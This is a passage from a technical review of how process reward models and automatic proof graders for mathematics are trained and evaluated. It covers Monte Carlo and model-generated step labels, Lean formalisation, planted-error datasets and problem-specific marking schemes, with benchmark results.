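It is also wrong to multiply scores that predict eventual success. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem gets scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 as it gets closer to the answer. The last score is already based on the whole solution, but the product is only 0.135. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked better for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or language-model labels.

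### Consensus filtering

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language model's labels put the first error in the same place. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 samples. A reward model trained on the rest did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

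Hard and soft labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered samples, probably because noise hid the difference. On the 1.5 million samples left after filtering, hard labels were clearly better. A soft label of 0.375 can come from a wrong step that three of eight continuations repaired or from a correct step that five of eight failed to finish, so it blurs the distinction the reward model is supposed to learn. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a "correct" label made the results worse.

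The final 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the model trained on PRM800K. It also beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks in best-of-8 selection, averaging 67.6%. For problems with known answers, a large automatically labelled dataset produced a better reward model than PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled dataset, which is good evidence against a strong version of the scarcity claim.

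However, the result depends on more than known answers, because the filter needs a language model that can read a solution and find its first error, which is the ability the reward model is meant to acquire. If the language model and the Monte Carlo labels make the same mistake, the filter won't catch it. The discarded solutions are probably harder to judge than the ones that remain, so the filter may remove some of the most useful examples. The 72-billion-parameter version of this reward model is the one whose score fell by more than half on Hard2Verify.

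Its advantage in selecting solutions was also modest. It averaged 69.3% in best-of-8 selection, against 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size. With 64 solutions per problem and a slightly different set of benchmarks, the outcome reward model led by 60.5% to 59.2%. Better step labels help a reward model find errors, but they make less difference to how often it selects a correct answer.

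### Correcting noisy labels

Several methods from 2026 try to make better use of known answers. Xie and colleagues correct Monte Carlo labels in two stages. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the fraction example, the three continuations that redo the expansion would count as failures, so the wrong step would get a soft label of 0 and a hard label of "wrong".

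This can't help when a step is correct but the completion model failed to finish the solution from it. For these steps, Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the corrected labels and use it to revise them. If the model's score for a step differs from the current label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. They repeat the process three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

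One test problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. Label correction is meant to help catch errors like this, which a continuation could still notice and go on to reach the right answer, 40. The reward model trained on uncorrected labels gave the faulty step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the first stage of correction and to 35.8 after the second.

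On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second, slightly above the 56.5 that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got with the human-labelled PRM800K and a similar base model. The corrected labels did better than the human ones on GSM8K and MATH. On the harder sets, correction closed most of the gap, but human labels still did better, with 50.7 on OlympiadBench compared with 44.1.

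The second stage assumes that most labels are already right, so that when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the model. This assumption is doubtful, because with the completion model and judge used to build the training set, correction raised agreement with human labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. If nearly a third of the labels are still wrong, and many are wrong in the same way, the reward model may learn the mistake and then confirm it. The improvement on ProcessBench suggests that this didn't happen often, but Xie and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and did not use them in reinforcement learning.

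The corrected labels helped less with best-of-8 selection. The average across four benchmarks rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, while majority voting reached 75.8%.

### Scoring steps without continuations

Lee and colleagues avoid continuations almost entirely. They measure how much a step changes a language model's probability of giving the known answer, compared with its probability of giving plausible wrong answers. The score of a step is

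[log p(right answer, given the step) − log p(right answer, without the step)] − the average of the same difference over four wrong answers

Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves the probability of each wrong answer. With natural logarithms, the score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. If the step instead doubles the probability of every answer, perhaps by making clear that the answer should be a whole number, the score is zero.

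The comparison with wrong answers was essential. Lee and colleagues measured how often the trained reward model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one. It did so 41.9% of the time with only the right-answer part of the formula, which is worse than guessing, and 76.5% of the time with both parts. Using both parts also raised accuracy in best-of-8 selection on 500 MATH problems from 41.6% to 50.4%.

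Labelling this way took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations, and the language model generated 98% fewer tokens. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 27.7 to 34.6. Because scores for first steps were noisy, Lee and colleagues also tried using Monte Carlo labels for first steps and the new scores for later steps. This raised F1 to 36.8 and took 70% less time than Monte Carlo labelling alone.

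These results suggest that the method can replace Monte Carlo labels using less compute, but it can't replace human labels. Its F1 on Omni-MATH was 24.8, up about six points from a very low base. Lee and colleagues also left extremely difficult problems out of the training data because the step rewards there can all fall to zero. If the labelling model can't begin to solve a problem, its probabilities can't indicate which steps make progress.

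The mathematical justification has a similar limit, and it supports the method less well than the experiments do. Lee and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of the Jeffreys divergence, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), where P and Q are the model's distributions over answers with and without the step, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They derive this by treating the known answer as if the model had sampled it from P, which is reasonable when the step makes the model almost certain of the right answer, but not when the step is wrong. The actual scores also ranged from about −3 to 3, although a Jeffreys divergence can't be negative.

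### Learning step rewards from outcomes

A reward model can also learn to score steps when its training labels apply only to whole solutions. In the implicit approach, developers train a language model as an outcome reward model and define its reward for a solution as

β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model)

where β is a constant. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this reward splits into a contribution from each step. The step scores require no labels of their own. They are reliable only if training assigns credit to the right steps, and the outcome labels do nothing to guarantee that.

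EurusPRM, a pair of 7-billion-parameter reward models, uses this approach. In tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, the two models scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench and wrongly reported errors in more than half of the correct solutions to GSM8K problems. They also had the lowest averages of the reward models tested in best-of-8 selection, at 61.6% and 62.0%. Results from two models don't rule out a better implementation, but they show that step scores derived from outcomes can be poor at identifying wrong steps.

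Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine outcome labels with a smaller number of human step labels. Their reward model predicts two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid argument, and that it repairs an argument containing an error. If gₜ is the probability that the argument is valid after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ × (1 − break probability) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) × repair probability

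with g₀ = 1. Suppose a solution makes a mistake in its second step and corrects it in the third. With break probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.1, and repair probabilities of 0.05 for the second step and 0.8 for the third, the scores are about 0.95, 0.10 and 0.81. Human labels train the scores of individual steps. An outcome label trains only the last score, but because this depends on every earlier break and repair probability, the training signal reaches the earlier steps too.

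Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every human-labelled one. They then removed each source in turn:

| Training labels | Best-of-N average | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

Outcome labels alone were almost as good as outcome and human labels combined for selecting a solution with the right answer, but removing the human labels lowered performance at locating errors by 9.6 points. Known answers can therefore reduce the number of human step labels a reward model needs, but in this experiment they couldn't replace those labels without a substantial loss.

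The method assumes that if the final answer is right, the argument is valid by the end, which is false when a solution reaches the right answer by luck. To limit this problem, Gan and colleagues used outcome-labelled solutions that a language model had already filtered, so here too the supervision didn't come from known answers alone.

None of these uses of known answers work for proof problems. If the task is to prove an inequality, every continuation ends with the same inequality, whether or not the argument is sound. A person or program would have to grade each continuation as a proof before it could count as a success, and a ten-step proof with eight continuations per step would require 80 gradings.

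## Can language models or proof checkers supply the labels?

Labelling proofs in bulk requires a machine that can judge the argument itself. A language model can assess whether a proof is correct, or it can insert an error into a correct proof, so the label is known in advance. A proof checker is far more reliable, but it works only on proofs written in a formal language. Most of these methods still need people to label a starting set or audit samples, but not to read every solution.

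### Agreement between several models

A simple approach is to ask several language models whether a proof is correct and keep the label if they agree. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a training set of 20,904 triplets, each with a problem, a proof and a verdict.

Reference solutions are all correct, so the researchers also needed flawed proofs. They took olympiad and Putnam problems from 1985 to 2025, left out geometry, and had four language models produce proofs. Sometimes a model wrote its own proof or rephrased a reference solution. Sometimes it filled in key steps that the researchers had deleted from a reference solution, which tended to produce subtle gaps in an otherwise sound argument.

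DeepSeek-R1 then judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed. If each judgment independently accepted 40% of flawed proofs, all five would accept only about 1% of them (0.4⁵). But the judgments may not be independent, because three come from the same model and a well-hidden flaw can fool different models, just as it can fool two human graders.

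Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore had people audit the labels. Proofs made in the same way tend to share flaws, so the researchers divided the proofs into slices, each with one problem source, one way of writing and one generator. People checked samples from each slice in three rounds. The researchers discarded the whole slice if people agreed with the models on less than 75% of the proofs in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

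Only 18 of the 30 slices passed, although the models had been unanimous about every proof. In the slices that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. A slice could pass with as few as 30 checked proofs, and 27 agreements out of 30 give 90% confidence only that the true agreement rate is above 79.1%. The audit took less than 100 hours, while marking the whole set would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more. About 15,000 of the final labels came from this procedure, and most of the rest are for reference solutions.

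The researchers used these labels to train models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which write an analysis before giving a verdict. They tested the models on the Open Proof Corpus and on 238 new proofs with human labels, including proofs on which the labelling models had disagreed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | New proofs | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, a labelling model | 74.5 | 82.7 |
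| GPT-5-mini, a labelling model | 74.6 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1, a labelling model | not given | 80.9 |
| 32B model before training | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| 32B model after training | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| 8B model before training | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| 8B model after training | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| 8B model trained on the Open Proof Corpus | 64.6 | 82.0 |

The last row shows the model that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on human labels, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter base. It did better on proofs from its own corpus and worse on the others. In this comparison, similarity between the training and test proofs seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a machine had labelled the training proofs. Similarity in style matters too. When Yang, Wang and colleagues rewrote the test proofs as forum posts, textbook passages or research articles, training the 8-billion-parameter model improved its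 accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 points.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many flawed proofs a model accepts. The results for different types of flaw imply that the trained 8-billion-parameter model rejected about 57% of flawed proofs, up from 44% before training, and still accepted about 43%. It accepted about 90% of correct proofs both before and after training, so all of its improvement came from rejecting more flawed ones.

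### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

If training rewards only the verdict, a model can reach the right verdict on a flawed proof while pointing to an error that doesn't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by training a second model to check the first one's reasons.

They started with 17,503 proof problems from competitions and had experts mark a sample of generated proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The reward model learned to write an analysis of a proof and then predict its mark. Its reward was

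1 − |predicted mark − expert mark|

so giving 0.5 to a proof that deserved 0 earned half the reward. Experts then marked a sample of the analyses themselves, judging whether the reported errors were real and justified the mark. The researchers trained the second model on those marks, and multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's score for its analysis. A correct mark with an invented reason then earned little.

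The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. The second model assigned these scores, so they are not independent evidence that the analyses improved.

As the generator got better, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs as follows:

1. The reward model writes n independent analyses of the proof.
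2. For every analysis that reports an error, the second model makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the error.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest mark that any analysis gave, this mark becomes the label. If no analysis contains a valid error, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure works because confirming a reported error is easier than finding it. Suppose a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain error. The chance that 64 analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so the label will probably be right even though a single analysis would usually miss the error. The second model has to be reliable, because 64 analyses also provide 64 chances to report a false error in a correct proof. If the chance of finding the error is zero, more analyses don't help and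 the flawed proof gets full marks.

The automated procedure fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no rate of agreement.

The best evidence that the labels worked is indirect. The final model wrote proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised them, and experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Its solutions to the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks. This suggests that unanimous approval was reliable on those competitions, but it gives little information about how many training labels were wrong, especially for the hardest problems, which the model still struggled with.

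### Planting errors

One way to get labelled proofs is to have a language model plant errors as it writes the proofs, so that the errors don't have to be found afterwards. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pipeline called TROJAN. The pipeline gives Claude Opus 4.6 a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and a target mark for each item in the scheme. Where the target is full marks, the model may closely paraphrase the reference solution. Elsewhere, it plants an error that should reduce the mark to the target.

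The same model then repeatedly criticises and revises the proof. It stops when the errors match the target according to two critiques in a row, or after five rounds. The result is a proof with a mark from 0 to 7 and an explanation of the mark. People still have to supply the reference solution and marking scheme for every problem, as well as one example of how to plant errors.

Matching an error to a mark is difficult because a mistake in a basic step can also invalidate the steps that depend on it and lose further points. When two experts audited 50 of TROJAN's proofs, the intended mark was within one point of theirs about 83% of the time and identical 67% of the time. The experts were always within one point of each other, so human disagreement doesn't explain the larger errors.

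Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Language models graded TROJAN's proofs slightly more accurately than proofs in which people had planted errors, although both sets used the same six olympiad problems.

Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on TROJAN's output, without extended reasoning. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises larger differences in marks more heavily. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, in points out of 7.

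| Model | Information given to the grader | Kappa, before and after | Typical error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | reference solution and marking scheme | 0.02, 0.35 | 4.00, 2.08 |
| 9 billion parameters | neither | 0.06, 0.07 | 2.52, 2.40 |
| 27 billion parameters | reference solution and marking scheme | 0.36, 0.47 | 2.98, 2.10 |
| 27 billion parameters | neither | −0.11, 0.06 | 4.12, 2.50 |

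With a reference solution and a marking scheme, both models clearly improved. Without them, the larger model's typical error fell a lot, but mainly because its marks were no longer 3.4 points too low on average. Its kappa stayed close to zero, so it could still barely tell good proofs from bad ones. Training on planted errors seems to have taught the models to compare a proof with a marking scheme, but very little about finding errors without one.

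Even the improvement with a marking scheme may not carry over to new problems. The training data came from only four competitions, and one of them, the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, also supplied all the problems in the human-marked benchmark. Ospanov and colleagues also describe the test data inconsistently, as TROJAN's own samples in one place and as a test of agreement with human graders in another.

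### Finding the first error without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model without step labels or known answers. They start from the premise that a language model's next-token probabilities contain information about whether a step is correct, even if the model hasn't been trained to judge steps.

Take the wrong solution to the fraction problem, which sets up the equation correctly, expands it to 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x = 7. To score the guess that the first error is in the second step, a program writes "+" after the first step and "−" after the second. It then reads off the probability that the language model gives each mark. Suppose the probability of "+" is 0.95 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The possible positions of the first error then get these scores:

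| First error | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 |
| Step 3 | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.114 |
| No error | 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.171 |

The second step is the most plausible choice. (The method adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which leads to the same order.)

Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this method, in which a language model judges one solution, by scoring several solutions together. They put the solutions in sequence in one text, each with its proposed marks, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. A reward model proposes an error position for every solution, and reinforcement learning makes proposals with a high joint score more likely. An extra term in the objective keeps the reward model from settling on one answer too early. After training, the reward model judges each solution separately, like any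 other process reward model.

The joint score can be very high when the proposed error position is the same in every solution, wherever the real errors are, probably because a repeated pattern is easy to predict. Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction for this case, but it is a serious weakness because it shows that the score rewards predictable marks, which are not always correct.

They trained the reward model on the solutions in PRM800K without using the labels. Both the reward model and the model that supplied the probabilities were based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table compares the reward model's F1 on ProcessBench with that of the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The last row repeats the earlier result for the human labels in PRM800K. That result came from a smaller base model specialised in mathematics.

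| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| Reward model trained without labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Training on joint scores helped most on the two harder sets, where it improved results by about 13 points. Human labels still gave better results on all four sets, although the size of that gap is uncertain because the base models differed.

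In best-of-8 selection, the reward model trained without labels averaged 60.1%, and one built on the same base model but trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward model can be useful without locating errors precisely. However, all nine supervised reward models in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes good labels from bad ones.

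This method requires no human labeling, but Lightman and colleagues had chosen many of the solutions in PRM800K using known answers and a reward model trained on human labels. Developers could also apply the method to proofs, since it doesn't need a final answer. Gadetsky and colleagues tested it only on benchmarks where answers are available, so its accuracy on proofs is unknown.

### What a proof checker guarantees

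Lean is a programming language in which people and language models can write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Lean also allows users to write the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof and to add their own axioms, so a complete proof must contain neither.

If a generator writes its proofs in Lean, the checker's verdict can serve directly as a reward. Yang and colleagues group this kind of reward with program execution and game results in their survey of training beyond human supervision, since none of these depend on another model's evaluation. No expert has to read the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

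A reward model for ordinary mathematical writing needs labels for proofs in prose. A language model can translate a prose proof into Lean, but the proof checker then tests only the translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can give a flawed proof the label "correct". They wrote a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

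The translating model has to produce code that Lean accepts, and it can do so by correcting the argument. A false proof can then pass, although a faithful translation of it would have failed. Monte Carlo labels have the same problem when a continuation repairs a wrong step. A failed translation isn't good evidence of an error either, because the model may be unable to formalise a correct proof. Formal checks can therefore mislabel both false and correct prose proofs, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

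A faithful translation has to resolve ambiguities in mathematical prose. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Programs may still be able to translate most ordinary proofs faithfully, but Lean can't certify that a translation is faithful, so a person or another language model has to compare it with the original.

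They found this kind of mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a prose paper and a Lean proof in September 2026. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different argument. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in the lemma within four minutes when the researchers asked it to compare the two versions, so language models can help with this check too.

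Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the label "true" for the theorem but provides no label for the prose proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

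On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean. Experts had never read most of these proofs, so the release is an example of a model writing proofs faster than anyone can check them.

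The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. A faithful formalisation of the faulty argument would have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have rejected the step. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit at OpenAI found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

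Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Formal checks may also cover some fields much better than others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, found seven relevant and told New Scientist that only one had a formal proof.

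Even the formalised results in this collection would be hard to use for training a reward model. The Lean proofs show that the theorems are true, but not that the prose arguments are valid. If some kinds of proof are easier to formalise, the labelled examples will also over-represent them. Training would require labelled failures as well. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and Infobae reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. The failed attempts could supply negative examples, but someone would still have to find where each one goes wrong.

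Formalising more of the results would take computation as well as checking time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. It is possible to formalise every result in a small release. Quartz reported in August that OpenAI had published solutions to ten long-standing problems with Lean proofs that contained no placeholders.

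### Can a labelling model teach what it cannot detect?

There is good evidence that a reward model can become more accurate than the models that label its training data. The 32-billion-parameter ProofVerifier was nearly eight points more accurate on new proofs than GPT-5-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash, two of its three labelling models. Random mistakes in single judgments matter less across thousands of labels, and requiring unanimous judgments removes many of them. Human audits also helped by removing the worst parts of the data.

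Gadetsky and colleagues' result is easier to interpret, because the same language model provided the training signal and served as the baseline. Their reward model scored about 11 points higher on average on ProcessBench than the language model did when it judged solutions one at a time. The language model must have contained information about errors that its separate judgments didn't reflect.

In these cases, the labelling model could detect the errors under better conditions. Even if it finds an error in only one reading out of twenty, a procedure like that of Shao and colleagues can turn that finding into a correct label. The reward model can then learn to find similar errors in a single reading.

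When the labelling models never detect an error, the proof gets the label "correct", and training then rewards the reward model for accepting it. In the slices they approved, ProofVerifier's human auditors disagreed with about 5.7% of the labels they checked. All five judgments had agreed on each of those labels, so more votes from the same models would probably not have changed them. At that rate, about 860 of the roughly 15,000 machine labels would be wrong, though some of the disagreements may be the auditors' mistakes. On the Open Proof Corpus, whose proofs came from outside the pipeline, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than Gemini-2.5-Flash. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

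Planted errors can avoid this limit, because the label doesn't depend on anyone finding the error. TROJAN loses some of this advantage because the same model critiques its own work, and an error too subtle for the critique to catch may look like a failure to meet the target mark. But the model can compare the proof with a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a grader of new mathematics would not have.

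A direct test would be to collect flawed proofs that every labelling model accepts and measure how many the trained reward model rejects. Experts would have to find those flaws, so the test would still need some of the human labels that the automatic methods are meant to replace.

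## Why does each problem need its own scoring standard?

After finding every error in a proof, a grader still has to decide what mark it should get. Two graders can agree that a solution breaks off halfway and still disagree about whether the finished half deserves one point or four. The standard for validity is nearly the same for every problem, since dividing by zero ruins an argument in number theory just as it does in algebra. But partial credit depends on what is hard in each problem, because the step that contains the main idea should earn more than a step that any solver would write down. If scoring standards vary from problem to problem, as *LLaMA-Berry* claims, most of the variation should be in partial credit.

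Luong and colleagues point out that grading a proof written in ordinary prose is partly subjective, because the grader has to decide whether each claim has enough justification. A lemma that a solver can cite without proof in one problem may need a full proof in another, where proving it is most of the work.

### Marking one problem

ProofBench, the set of expert-marked proofs that Ma and colleagues built, has a marking scheme for every problem. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for example, concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

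The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four stages. Each stage is a checkpoint in the marking scheme:

1. Reduction (1 point). Any k + 1 of the roots give a smaller polynomial with the same property, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1. A complete proof for k = 1 also earns this point.
2. Pigeonhole argument (2 points). Leaving out one root at a time gives n divisors of degree n − 1. Each has a zero coefficient, which can't be the first or the last, so only n − 2 positions remain. Two of the divisors must therefore have a zero in the same position.
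3. Consecutive zeros (2 points). These two divisors are (x + r)Q and (x + s)Q for some polynomial Q. If the shared zero is the coefficient of xᵐ, and Q has coefficients b, then r·bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and s·bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0. Since r and s differ, bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are both zero.
4. Lemma (2 points). A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots. A partial proof of the lemma earns 1 point.

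The scheme also caps a solution at 6 points if it doesn't justify the reduction, 5 if the lemma is flawed, and 3 if it stops after the pigeonhole argument. A solution loses 1 point for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that r and s differ. It earns nothing for an unjustified reduction, a theorem that the solver merely states, a check of specific examples, or the remark that none of the roots is zero.

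Some of this scoring standard would apply to any problem. The third stage fails if r = s, and a careful reader of any proof should notice when the solver ignores a case like that. But deducting one point for this gap is a decision about this problem, as is giving no points for showing that the roots aren't zero. In another problem, showing that a root isn't zero could be the main difficulty.

Suppose a grader has to mark two partial solutions. The first is unfinished. It justifies the reduction and finds two divisors with a zero in the same position, then stops. The second goes through all four stages but has a gap, because it proves the lemma only when the missing terms are those in x and x².

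IMO-Bench, the suite of benchmarks that includes IMO-GradingBench, has a general scale for all problems. A fully correct and rigorous solution gets 7, an almost correct one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1, and anything else gets 0. The two solutions could receive these marks:

| Solution | Mark with the scheme | Mark on the general scale |
|---|---|---|
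| Unfinished | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 or 0 |
| With a gap | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, which the cap lowers to 5 | 6 or 1 |

On the general scale, the solution with a gap gets 6 if the missing cases of the lemma count as a small gap. But the instructions for IMO-Bench's automatic grader don't allow a 6 when a solution lacks the proof of a major component, and the solution then gets 1 instead. The five-point difference depends on the grader's opinion of how important the lemma is, whereas the marking scheme sets its importance in advance. The unfinished solution gets 1 only if the pigeonhole argument counts as substantial progress.

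Luong and colleagues wrote guidelines for each problem, which take precedence over the general scale, especially for partial credit. They let human experts give any whole mark from 0 to 7. They observe that most olympiad solutions get either 0 to 2 points or 5 to 7, so difficult decisions about the middle of the scale affect a minority of solutions.

### What a scheme adds to an automatic grader

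Ma and colleagues measured how much a marking scheme helps language models grade proofs. They used ProofBench, which has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, giving 435 proofs, which experts marked using the scheme. Six language models then marked the same proofs with different amounts of information. The table shows the results for o3, the most accurate grader. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the grader's mark and the experts' mark, and bias is positive if the grader's marks were higher than the experts' on average.

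| Information given to o3 | Mean absolute error | Within one point of the experts | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.680 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.330 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.069 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.964 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

The marking scheme alone reduced the error by 0.61 points and the reference solution alone by 0.35. Using both looks slightly better than using only the scheme, but each error figure has a margin of 0.12 to 0.15 points, so the difference could be noise. The other five graders did a little better with the scheme alone than with both. The reference solution barely helped DeepSeek-R1, whose error was 2.84 with no extra information, 2.74 with a reference solution and 1.30 with a scheme. A reference solution gives one way to solve the problem but not how much each part is worth.

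Without either, graders gave bad proofs especially inflated marks. When the experts gave a proof 0, 1 or 2 points, o3 gave it 1.7 points too many on average. But o3 gave good proofs lower marks without the extra information than with it. This compressed the marks towards the middle, which is a serious fault in a reward model because it then penalizes the generator too little for a bad proof.

The over-scoring was probably related to o3's own difficulty with the problems, since a grader that can't solve a problem has no good way to tell how close an attempt is to a full solution. When o3 graded without extra information, it gave 1.4 points too many on problems where its own proof earned 2 points or fewer.

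The same weakness is more pronounced when the proofs come from weaker generators. Two small models attempted 36 of the problems, and about 70% of their proofs earned no points. Without extra information, DeepSeek-R1's marks were off by 3.65 points on average, even though these proofs should be easy to mark. With both the scheme and the reference solution, the average error was 0.75.

A scheme can't make up for a grader that doesn't follow the mathematics. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was off by 3.19 points even with the scheme, because it gave nearly every weak proof too much credit.

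The final version of the grader, ProofGrader, has o3 mark each proof five times using the marking scheme and the reference solution, then takes the median. This lowered the error only slightly, to 0.926. ProofGrader still scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low.

Some of these mistakes came from the way o3 used the scheme. It gave high marks to proofs whose layout resembled the scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, even when the central claim was false. In other cases it penalized one flaw twice, first by withholding every checkpoint that depended on the flaw and then by applying a deduction for a major error, so a proof with real progress could score 0.

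### Does it have to be the experts' scheme?

The experts in the ProofBench experiment used the same schemes as the automatic graders, which makes it harder to tell why a scheme improves agreement. It might help the grader understand the problem, or it might simply reveal the conventions behind the experts' marks. If the experts give 2 points for the pigeonhole argument, a grader that has read their scheme will also give 2, even if 3 would have been just as reasonable.

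Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 different schemes for the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original schemes and a new set from the same prompt, and o3 wrote another set.

| Marking scheme given to o3, with the reference solution | Mean absolute error | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.330 | 65.3% |
| The experts' scheme | 0.964 | 76.5% |
| New scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.156 | 70.0% |
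| New scheme by o3 | 1.196 | 70.4% |

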